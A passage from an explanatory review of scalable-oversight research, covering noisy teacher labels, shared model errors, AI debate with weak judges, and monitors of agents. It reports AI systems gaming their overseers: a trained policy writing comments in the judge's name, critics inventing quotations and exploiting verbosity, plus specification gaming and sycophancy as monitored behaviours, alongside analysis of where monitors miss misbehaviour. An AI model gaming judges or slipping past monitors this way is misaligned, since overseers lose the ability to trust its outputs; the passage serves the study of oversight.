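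Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the true answers to decide how many labels to keep in the general-knowledge tests, which a developer could not do. They suggest instead labelling a small sample from the target task, measuring the error rate above each trust score, and choosing the lowest score for which the upper confidence limit on that rate is under 10%. In their example this kept 16% of the labels. An aggregate error measurement therefore sets the threshold for a model of where, but not why, the teacher errs.

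### What the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that developers should judge a teacher by the errors its student inherits, not by the errors it makes. They prove this for students that learn linearly from fixed features and minimise squared error. In the simplest case,

student's error = the part of the true answer that the student cannot represent + the part of the teacher's error that it can represent,

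where each part is an average square. The student filters out the rest of the teacher's error.

In one example, teachers with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. This would happen if the student's own limitations contributed 2 and the teacher's error split into parts of 4 and 1, with the student able to represent only the smaller part in the first case and only the larger part in the second. Combining several teachers to make their joint labels as accurate as possible can therefore give them the wrong weights, because it may discard a teacher whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

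Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the best weights for the teachers. They construct two situations in which the teachers and students give the same answers in both, but the best weights for the two teachers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. A few true labels can show which weights are better. The number of labels needed grows with the number of teachers, not with the size of the student's representation, because the labels are only needed to choose among the candidate students.

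The theory does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of language models, and all the experiments are synthetic. In one constructed set of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. Nobody has yet measured this correlation for real teachers.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) studied a different problem in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*: students that become confidently wrong where the teacher is unsure. They call this blind-spot deception, though their measure does not involve intent. They measure the share of the student's errors in which the student gives the right answer a confidence below 0.25 while the teacher gives it a confidence between 0.25 and 0.75. Across four training pipelines and two sets of human preferences, this share ranged from 0.2% to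 45.7%.

They split the error into bias, variance and covariance to find a warning sign. The variance of the student's confidence predicted the share best, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings, against 0.60 for the covariance between student and teacher. Part of this correlation is probably built into the measure, because in the settings with the lowest variance, the standard deviation of confidence was about 0.12, so the student could seldom be confidently wrong.

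The differences between teachers are harder to explain this way. When the student was trained by reinforcement learning, the blind-spot problem was larger on one dataset with a teacher also trained by reinforcement learning, and larger on the other with a teacher trained by imitation. But the student's variance was higher with the reinforcement-learning teacher on both datasets. So it also seems to matter which cases the teacher is unsure about. A developer can find those cases without labels and ask people to check them.

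### Errors that models share

A student can correct its teacher, or learn from it, only where the two differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each picks according to its stated probabilities. Chance agreement is what independent models with the same accuracies as these two would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are 80% accurate on questions with four options would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%, of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which a simple correlation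 of errors does not.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the two models scored 41% and 51% on a multiple-choice version. A judge will presumably accept a mistake that comes from a misconception it shares, so the higher scores don't necessarily reflect a preference for a familiar style.

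In weak-to-strong training across 12 teacher-student pairs and 15 tasks, students improved less when they were more similar to their teachers. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. The teachers averaged 79.2%, and students trained on true labels averaged 86.3%.

To find the source of the gain, they compared the teacher with a student trained on true labels. When only the teacher was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it had not simply copied the teacher's errors. When only the teacher was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time, which suggests that it had learned something true labels had not brought out. An ideal combination of the teacher and the student trained on true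 labels would be 89.2% accurate, but would require knowing which one to believe on each question.

Training one model on another's labels may help less as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them.

Newer studies also find that models' errors overlap heavily. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a benchmark question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than their average pairwise correlation would predict. Changing the type of judge may not help either, since language-model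 judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors. These studies use different tasks and measures, so they don't show whether the overlap is still growing.

Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim as

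*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their rates of accepting false claims and ρ is the correlation between those errors. If both rates are 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate reduces them to 6.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading their verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some shared errors can be detected without labels. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they share an error. But this check misses the error if both models accept only the false statement.

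### When one accuracy figure is enough

A developer can choose a teacher by accuracy alone when the teachers' errors are random and equally common in both directions. Accuracy then affects only how many labels the student needs, not how good it becomes. A teacher that is wrong 20% of the time requires about three times as many labels for each kind of question as one that is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are random but more common in one direction, the developer needs to know the error rate in each direction to correct the labels.

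A teacher that is 80% accurate may train a better student than one that is 90% accurate if the more accurate teacher's errors follow a pattern that the student can learn. The simplest remedy is to train a small student on each teacher's labels and compare the students on a few hundred true labels. This black-box test identifies the better teacher without explaining its errors, but it does not correct any pattern in them.

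When nobody can supply true labels for the target task, the developer has to assume that the teacher's errors on it resemble its errors on a task people can check. Trust functions rely on this assumption, which held fairly well when moving from easier to harder mathematics but not from chess to general knowledge.

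## Judges of debates

A weak judge can also get help from a second model as capable as the one it oversees. In one common form of debate, a proposer answers a question and defends the answer, a critic looks for flaws in it, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is right. If developers use debate for training, the proposer earns a reward when the judge accepts the answer, and the critic when the judge rejects it.

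The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), suggested two ways to cope with fallible judges. One was to take a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges, which does not require a model of their errors. It also suggested finding out which questions people cannot judge with confidence, a first step toward such a model.

### A critic that can overrule the judge

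In principle, people could settle a hard question by repeatedly splitting it into easier ones and answering the easiest directly, but there would usually be far too many to answer. In a debate, the critic picks the step where the proposer's reasoning looks weakest, the debaters repeat the process within that step, and people answer only the last question they reach.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, works out UK AISI's proposal, mentioned earlier, for coping with systematic errors in those human answers. To avoid such errors, the argument has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving assumes only that

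Pr(the human answer to *x* is wrong) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from a distribution μ.

This is an aggregate assumption because it does not specify where or why people err. But the protocol guards against the worst possible arrangement of errors, whereas a correction such as Rogan-Gladen adjusts only for their average effect.

It does so by letting the critic choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, the critic can replace the human answer with any other. If both debaters play perfectly, the proposer wins exactly when it has an argument that holds up no matter which fraction ε of the answers is wrong.

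Suppose there are a million equally common questions and ε is 1%, so the critic can overrule 10,000 answers. If the proposer's argument rests on 50 particular questions, the critic can overrule the answers to all of them and win, even if people answered every one correctly. The protocol therefore rejects true claims that depend on a few human judgments. But if 100,000 questions bear on the claim, and the argument needs only most of the answers to support it, the critic can overrule at most a tenth of them. The critic must supply the knowledge of where people err, and must find the set of answers whose reversal would most damage the argument.

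The choice of μ matters a great deal. Suppose people always get one odd kind of question wrong, and such questions make up 0.5% of those they ordinarily meet. If μ is the distribution of ordinary questions, people satisfy the assumption with ε at 1%. But trained debaters might steer 60% of debates to the odd questions, and people would then give the wrong answer in all of those debates. The same gap between the audit distribution and the policy-induced distribution undermines old corrections to a judge. Irving points out that developers can learn which questions trained debaters ask by watching them, but may not know the natural distribution. Under either distribution, it remains an assumption that people are right on all but ε of the questions.

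In practice, the critic's set is too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic at the start and asking it, for each question, whether to overrule the answer. Resetting the copy every time keeps its decisions consistent, and the developer can check that it does not overrule too often by asking it about random questions from μ. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid this. It is also unclear how much of the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power, because the critic can then use only sets that are easy to describe.

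In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with the human ones. Irving suggested two approaches. For some questions, developers can get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time, and this gives some idea of ε if they know μ. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the debates stop making progress and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that the second approach "isn't amazing". It sets ε near the most error the debates can guard against while still making progress, which may be less than people actually make.

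In another objection from the comments, the judge is not a human but an oracle that can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the critic can overrule every answer that bears on it, since these are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. The proposer can then win only where it doesn't need the oracle. This assumes that the critic chooses which answers to overrule after seeing the question. In Irving's step-by-step version the question comes first, so the objection seems to apply.

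By 2026, Bowkis, Irving and other researchers at the institute had warned that debate may also fail on the fuzzy tasks common in alignment research, because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten experiments that all rely on the same faulty measurement look like strong support for a claim, and a judge who examines any one of them may find nothing wrong.

### When a critic helps

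Another aggregate approach predicts how well a judge will do from its general ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game and give each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess: *G* for its skill as an overseer and *H* for its skill as the opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating these ratings to a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, which lets them predict the outcome from the gap in general ability alone.

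In debates about TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but did not win more often as debaters. The debater result is expected because the two debaters argue against each other. Engels and colleagues find the pattern promising because it suggests that a better judge helps even when the debaters are very persuasive.

The prediction for a large gap is less encouraging. When the overseen model's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's, debate is predicted to succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, including one where the overseer must spot malicious code. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of all debates, while a random player would almost never win the other games. The 51.7% is also the rate with the best use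 of intermediate models, where each model, once checked, helps oversee a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 70% of the time, for example, succeed together only 49% of the time.

The prediction does not account for the judge's particular mistakes. Engels and colleagues explicitly leave out the possibility that some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true. Irving's veto is meant to handle this kind of systematic error.

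Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a more specific predictor. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check. The proposer wrote and defended a solution, and the critic could agree or disagree with it. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge heard only the proposer. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot do well just by approving everything.

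The table shows all five pairings of debaters and judge. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the answer for itself.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from the critic, in points | Own checking, no critic | Own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
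| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure.

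Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong answers. The false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the three successful pairings, while the share of right answers rejected stayed about the same. Hearing only the proposer had made judges more likely to approve both right and wrong answers. A critic could point to an input on which the program failed, or to an example that contradicted the proposed rule. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception because it started out too strict, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more right answers.

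Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped. Both failed in the two where it did nothing, and in those the critic was at most 0.7 points better than the judge. Whether models were better at checking solutions than at producing them did not predict whether debate helped, because this was true in all five pairings.

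Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal acknowledge in *When does debate help a weak judge* that five pairings cannot show that both conditions are necessary. None of the pairings combined a good critic with a judge that failed to check. Such a judge might still have gained by simply believing the critic, so checking may matter mainly when the critic is mistaken or dishonest. The critics in this experiment were not trained to win debates. Elasky and colleagues also describe the results as a threshold in the judge's capability, which is closer to the view of Engels and colleagues. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two descriptions.

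A developer could test both conditions before relying on debate. The developer can find out whether the critic beats the judge by comparing their aggregate scores on labelled answers. But finding out whether the judge checks the critic's claims means looking for a particular way of failing, so somebody has to read what the judge wrote.

### Debates designed to exploit the judge

Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four biases, which they call anchoring, fallacy oversight, pro-jargon and verbosity. Language models debated who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. Each story had 17 debates, one ordinary and 16 in which one side's speeches targeted one of the biases, making 68 in total. Half of the manipulated debates favoured the side accusing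 the real culprit, and half favoured the side accusing an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a bonus for naming the culprit.

Across all four types, manipulation shifted people's choices towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though the evidence in the stories was the same and the opponent could reply. These techniques can help an honest debater as much as a dishonest one, so they make winning a less reliable sign of being right but don't always favour the liar.

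The estimates for the individual biases were similar, but none was statistically significant.

| Bias | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Pro-jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy oversight | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Only about 75 people saw each type of manipulation. A study of this design would need about 250 people per bias to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 8.6 points. It would need about 2,400 people per bias to tell whether one bias is four points stronger than another, which is the largest difference in the table. Diagnosing failures one by one therefore takes many more people than showing that judges can be manipulated, and even more if biases interact.

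A developer cannot tell from the pooled figure what to repair, though. Limiting the length of speeches might deal with verbosity but would not reduce anchoring. Subtracting 8.6 points from a verdict also requires knowing which side manipulated the judge.

Reading individual failures is an easier way to find out what to test. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which their best AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had reached the wrong verdict. On a set of logic problems, 11 of the 12 failures came from the judge's own errors of logic, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The causes were more varied on TruthfulQA, where six failures involved ambiguous questions and one was an error of logic. These are too few cases to establish rates, but they suggest that the two tasks need different fixes.

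Before the study, Liu and colleagues tried each manipulated debate on six language models, and rewrote it if no model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side or if any changed away from it. The 8.6 points are therefore not an estimate of the effect of a typical debate. They also told the debaters which techniques to use, so the study does not show whether models would learn these techniques on their own.

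Speaking order was not one of the four biases, but it may matter as much as they do. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. By comparison, moving a manipulation from one side to the other changed people's choices by about 17 points. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the difference could partly reflect which two stories were easier.

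Some results hint at remedies. The 88 people who could say which side was manipulating them chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified the manipulator after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see manipulation in a side they have already rejected. Participants who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest trying checklists that direct judges to the evidence, alongside explicit models of human bias. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* describes building such models as the project's longer-term aim, but the October study does not include one.

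### Judges who already have an opinion

In practice, judges often know which answer the AI system would give and assume that it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues recreated this situation in two experiments that were simpler than a full debate. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine or an artificial language with the help of a chatbot that got three of the four right when asked directly. Half of them first read arguments the chatbot had written for both possible answers.

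People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the other group was right 69% of the time. Neither did better than the chatbot, which was right 75% of the time. The arguments made no significant difference overall, but they raised accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AI judges in 2024. Debate helped when the overseen model was wrong but lowered accuracy when it was right.

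Overall accuracy is a misleading target here. Someone who always accepts the chatbot's answer will be right 75% of the time but will contribute nothing as an overseer. Their sensitivity is 1 and their specificity is 0, so their Youden's *J* is zero. A protocol that catches more of the model's mistakes may be worth having even if it leaves accuracy unchanged, although the finding about those mistakes came from an exploratory analysis.

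In the second experiment, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half also received a model-written list of points to investigate. The list did not help, and both groups were right about as often as the model. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both people and chatbots working alone. They suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything its overseers do. In the published version, they stress that these results concern only simple protocols and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

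Full debates may do more to change minds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The experimenters selected human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy on the specific claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In a separate group that heard from a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

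The comparison is less clear than it looks because the debate group, unlike the consultancy group, started below 50%. Anything that made its members less confident would have raised their accuracy. The percentages also imply 92 judges, and a group of that size could score 57.6% by guessing.

AI judges gave mixed results. When the judges were not told what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, and with a true belief it rose from 91% to 93%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given a false belief, improved from 4% to 20%. The same protocol can therefore correct one judge's errors and entrench another's, so a developer would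 have to test the particular judge to know the effect.

Carro and colleagues also tried the 2018 proposal to let judges vote. Weighting human votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, the highest for human judges. Individual judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same sample. Weighting votes by confidence and selecting confident judges both treat the judges as black boxes.

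Voting improved the accuracy of AI judges little, and going from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. The panels that voted consisted of copies of one model, which presumably shared most of their errors. Discussion among seven judges drawn from several models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while discussion among seven copies of the same model lowered it slightly. In panels of copies, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than a wrong one, even though those with the correct answer had been more confident.

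### Training with a critic

A critic that helps a judge label fixed answers may not help once training begins, because the critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) saw judge hacking in some cases merely from choosing the best of several attempts at each speech.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

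The same policy wrote a solution as proposer and argued as critic that the solution was wrong. The judge then gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight favoured the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

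They tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily while the policy's reward rose, which is the judge hacking described earlier. The policy learned to write comments in the judge's name, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost all its solutions. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and the policy did not learn to do this.

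The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when it trained on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that, after the peak, accuracy held up under debate but declined in the baseline. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot know when to stop training.

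Slower learning may account for part of this stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. These changes would delay judge hacking even if the critic did nothing, though it is less obvious why they would raise the peak. Training the critic also seems to have been essential, because preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the baseline.

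A second round, in which the proposer replies to the critique, helped only when the judge was weak. The lack of benefit with the standard judge agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that the critic's first statement accounts for nearly all the gain. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. When the proposer could reply, the policy's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the standard judge and a single critique. But the debates were worse, with critics inventing quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. The weakened judge often believed them when the proposer had no chance to reply.

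After training, critics behaved the same way whether the prompt told them to be honest, confirming correct solutions and criticising only real flaws, or to make the strongest case against the solution. This was because they earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It learned only slowly, although another version of the critic had learned to recognise correct solutions accurately. As in Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful pairings, a judge that does not respond to good arguments limits what any critic can achieve.

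Debate also needed an explicit fix before it worked. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The critic learned to exploit verbosity from the reward alone, whereas Liu and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to do so. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which restored the balance between the players. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some such way.

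The general method thus protected the judge from errors that nobody had listed, but only after the researchers had identified one specific bias and limited its effect. They limited the length of the critique but not the solution, which avoided the direct pressure on answers that made a length penalty harmful in the experiments by Lamparth and colleagues. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. At that limit, critics also began to use bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, though the policy's accuracy held. A developer without an answer key could not have detected the original problem from the critic's win rate alone, since a critic should win almost every debate if almost every solution is wrong.

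## Monitors of working systems

Unlike a debate judge, which rules on questions somebody has chosen to ask, a monitor watches an AI system at work, where nearly everything it reads is harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that developers use monitoring and intervention methods on nearly all frontier AI systems, though with varying rigour. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn write that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies.

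A monitor can read an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the messages it sends. These show what the agent did but not always why, and a harmful purpose may become clear only after the damage is done. A monitor can also read the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do, which may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. It can also read the model's internal activity. This exists even when the model writes nothing down, but it consists of long lists of numbers. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, note that developers now commonly have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

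### When misbehaviour is rare

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad. Its monitor misses 20% of the bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Bad actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| **No alarm** | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

This monitor's Youden's *J* is 0.79, better than that of most judges discussed so far, yet only one alarm in 126 is real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to find the 80 bad actions. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008%. Accuracy is useless here, since the monitor is right 99.0% of the time and a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

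The developer could have a second monitor with the same error rates check the first one's alarms. If the two made mistakes independently, 64 real alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. But if the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain. AI judges share many of their errors, so the actual number may be closer to 5,000 than to 100.

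The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the share of actions that raise an alarm to estimate the true rate of misbehaviour, and it is right on average if the monitor's error rates are known exactly. However, a false alarm rate estimated from 1,000 harmless actions has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, some 30 times the rate of misbehaviour. Such a sample would produce ten false alarms on average, but seven or 13 would not be unusual. The corrected estimate would be about 3,900 bad actions in the million with seven false alarms and about minus 3,700 with 13. The developer would need to label roughly a million harmless actions to reduce the standard error to the rate of misbehaviour. Even if the false alarm rate were known perfectly, the estimate would be unreliable, because chance alone makes the number of false alarms in the million vary by about 100 either way, more than the 80 real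 alarms.

Reviewing every alarm avoids this problem because the reviewers count the real ones, but it gives no information about the misses. A random audit of 1,000 actions has a 90% chance of containing no bad action. If people checked 3,000 actions that had raised no alarm and found nothing wrong, they could say with 95% confidence only that the monitor had missed fewer than about 1,000 bad actions, when the real number is 20.

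A developer can also estimate the misses by having two monitors read everything and comparing what they catch, a method biologists use to count wild animals. If each monitor catches 80 bad actions and 64 of these are the same, then each catches 80% of what the other catches. That suggests each catches 80% of all bad actions, which would make the total 100. This calculation also requires the monitors' errors to be independent. If both catch the same 80 and miss the same 20, the estimated total is 80, and the developer will conclude that neither monitor misses anything.

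### Staged misbehaviour

Misbehaviour is rare, so the usual way to measure a monitor's miss rate is to stage bad cases and count how many it misses. A hundred staged cases are enough to measure a 20% miss rate to within about eight percentage points, whereas a random sample would need about a million actions to include that many bad ones. The estimate applies to real misbehaviour only if the monitor misses it as often as the staged kind.

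Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built 1,505 staged cases and matched each with a harmless response to the same task. They covered three types of misbehaviour:

- Safety and permission violations include insecure code and answers to harmful requests.
- Sycophancy and bias cases come from models that answered a question correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after a misleading cue.
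- Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored without doing the task.

Among 22 language models tested as monitors, miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Part of this trade-off probably reflects different thresholds for raising an alarm, as signal detection theory would predict. The monitors also differed in ability, since many did worse than others on both measures.

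The errors also depended on the type of misbehaviour. Monitors caught safety and permission violations most easily. Asking them to quote evidence for their verdicts made them miss even fewer of these violations but sharply increased false alarms. With sycophancy, monitors raised few false alarms but missed many cases, and asking for evidence helped little. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the signs of sycophancy are spread through a response, with no single passage to quote.

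A second experiment shows how misleading a single miss rate can be. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise safety violations in code. Its miss rate on new cases of that type fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. If nine in ten staged cases were safety violations and the rest were specification gaming, the monitor would miss about 9% of them. If those proportions were reversed in real use, it would miss about 77%. In the example above, a 3% false alarm rate would mean 30,000 false alarms.

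Training on more kinds of misbehaviour did not solve the problem. After training on the full collection of 153,581 examples, the monitor missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before any training. The developer had identified and repaired several other failures, but the training did not cover specification gaming. Training only on sycophancy reduced misses for almost every type of misbehaviour but produced false alarm rates between 64% and 93%.

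Staged cases may also be easier than real ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues kept an example of specification gaming only if two experts agreed that it was one, because gaming is often hard to distinguish from incompetence. That makes the labels more reliable but probably removes the cases that a monitor would find hardest. An adversary searching for misses would look for cases that nobody has staged. A monitor that raised no false alarms on the 1,505 harmless cases could also have a false alarm rate of up to 0.2%, which is 25 times the rate at which half the alarms in the example would be real.

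Some bad actions never reach a monitor. If monitors cover 90% of an agent's work and miss 20% of the bad actions in that portion, they miss 28% of all bad actions. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test separate claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors can be trusted. A miss rate measured on staged cases mainly helps test the second claim.

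### Learning from two monitors' mistakes

If one monitor flags too much and another too little, a developer can use each one's correct verdicts to train a third, without knowing why either makes mistakes. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, tried this with GPT-4o-mini, the most oversensitive monitor in their tests, and GPT-5-nano, the least sensitive. Both monitors read Qwen3-4B's reasoning on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that a professor favoured a wrong answer. A response counted as misbehaviour if the model switched to the cued answer.

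They collected 7,352 pairs of monitor reports on the same reasoning, one right and one wrong, and trained a Qwen3-4B monitor to prefer the right ones. They scored each monitor by the harmonic mean of one minus the share of responses it wrongly flagged and one minus the share in which it missed misbehaviour. They report that the trained monitor had the highest score for six of the eight types of cue.

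The improvement is smaller than that suggests. Averaged over all eight types of cue and four sets of questions, the score was 84.6 before training and 83.4 after. It fell from 82.7 to 68.6 for cues that offered the model information it was not authorised to use, which are arguably the closest to real misbehaviour. For the other seven types together, it rose slightly, from 84.8 to 85.5. Before training, the model already scored far higher than GPT-4o-mini and, in most tests, higher than GPT-5-nano, so training on their verdicts had little room to improve it.

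A monitor could also score well by never flagging anything. Cues swayed roughly 20% to 27% of the answers, depending on the model, so such a monitor would score between 84 and 89, about as well as the trained one. If only one case in 10,000 were bad, it would score almost 100.

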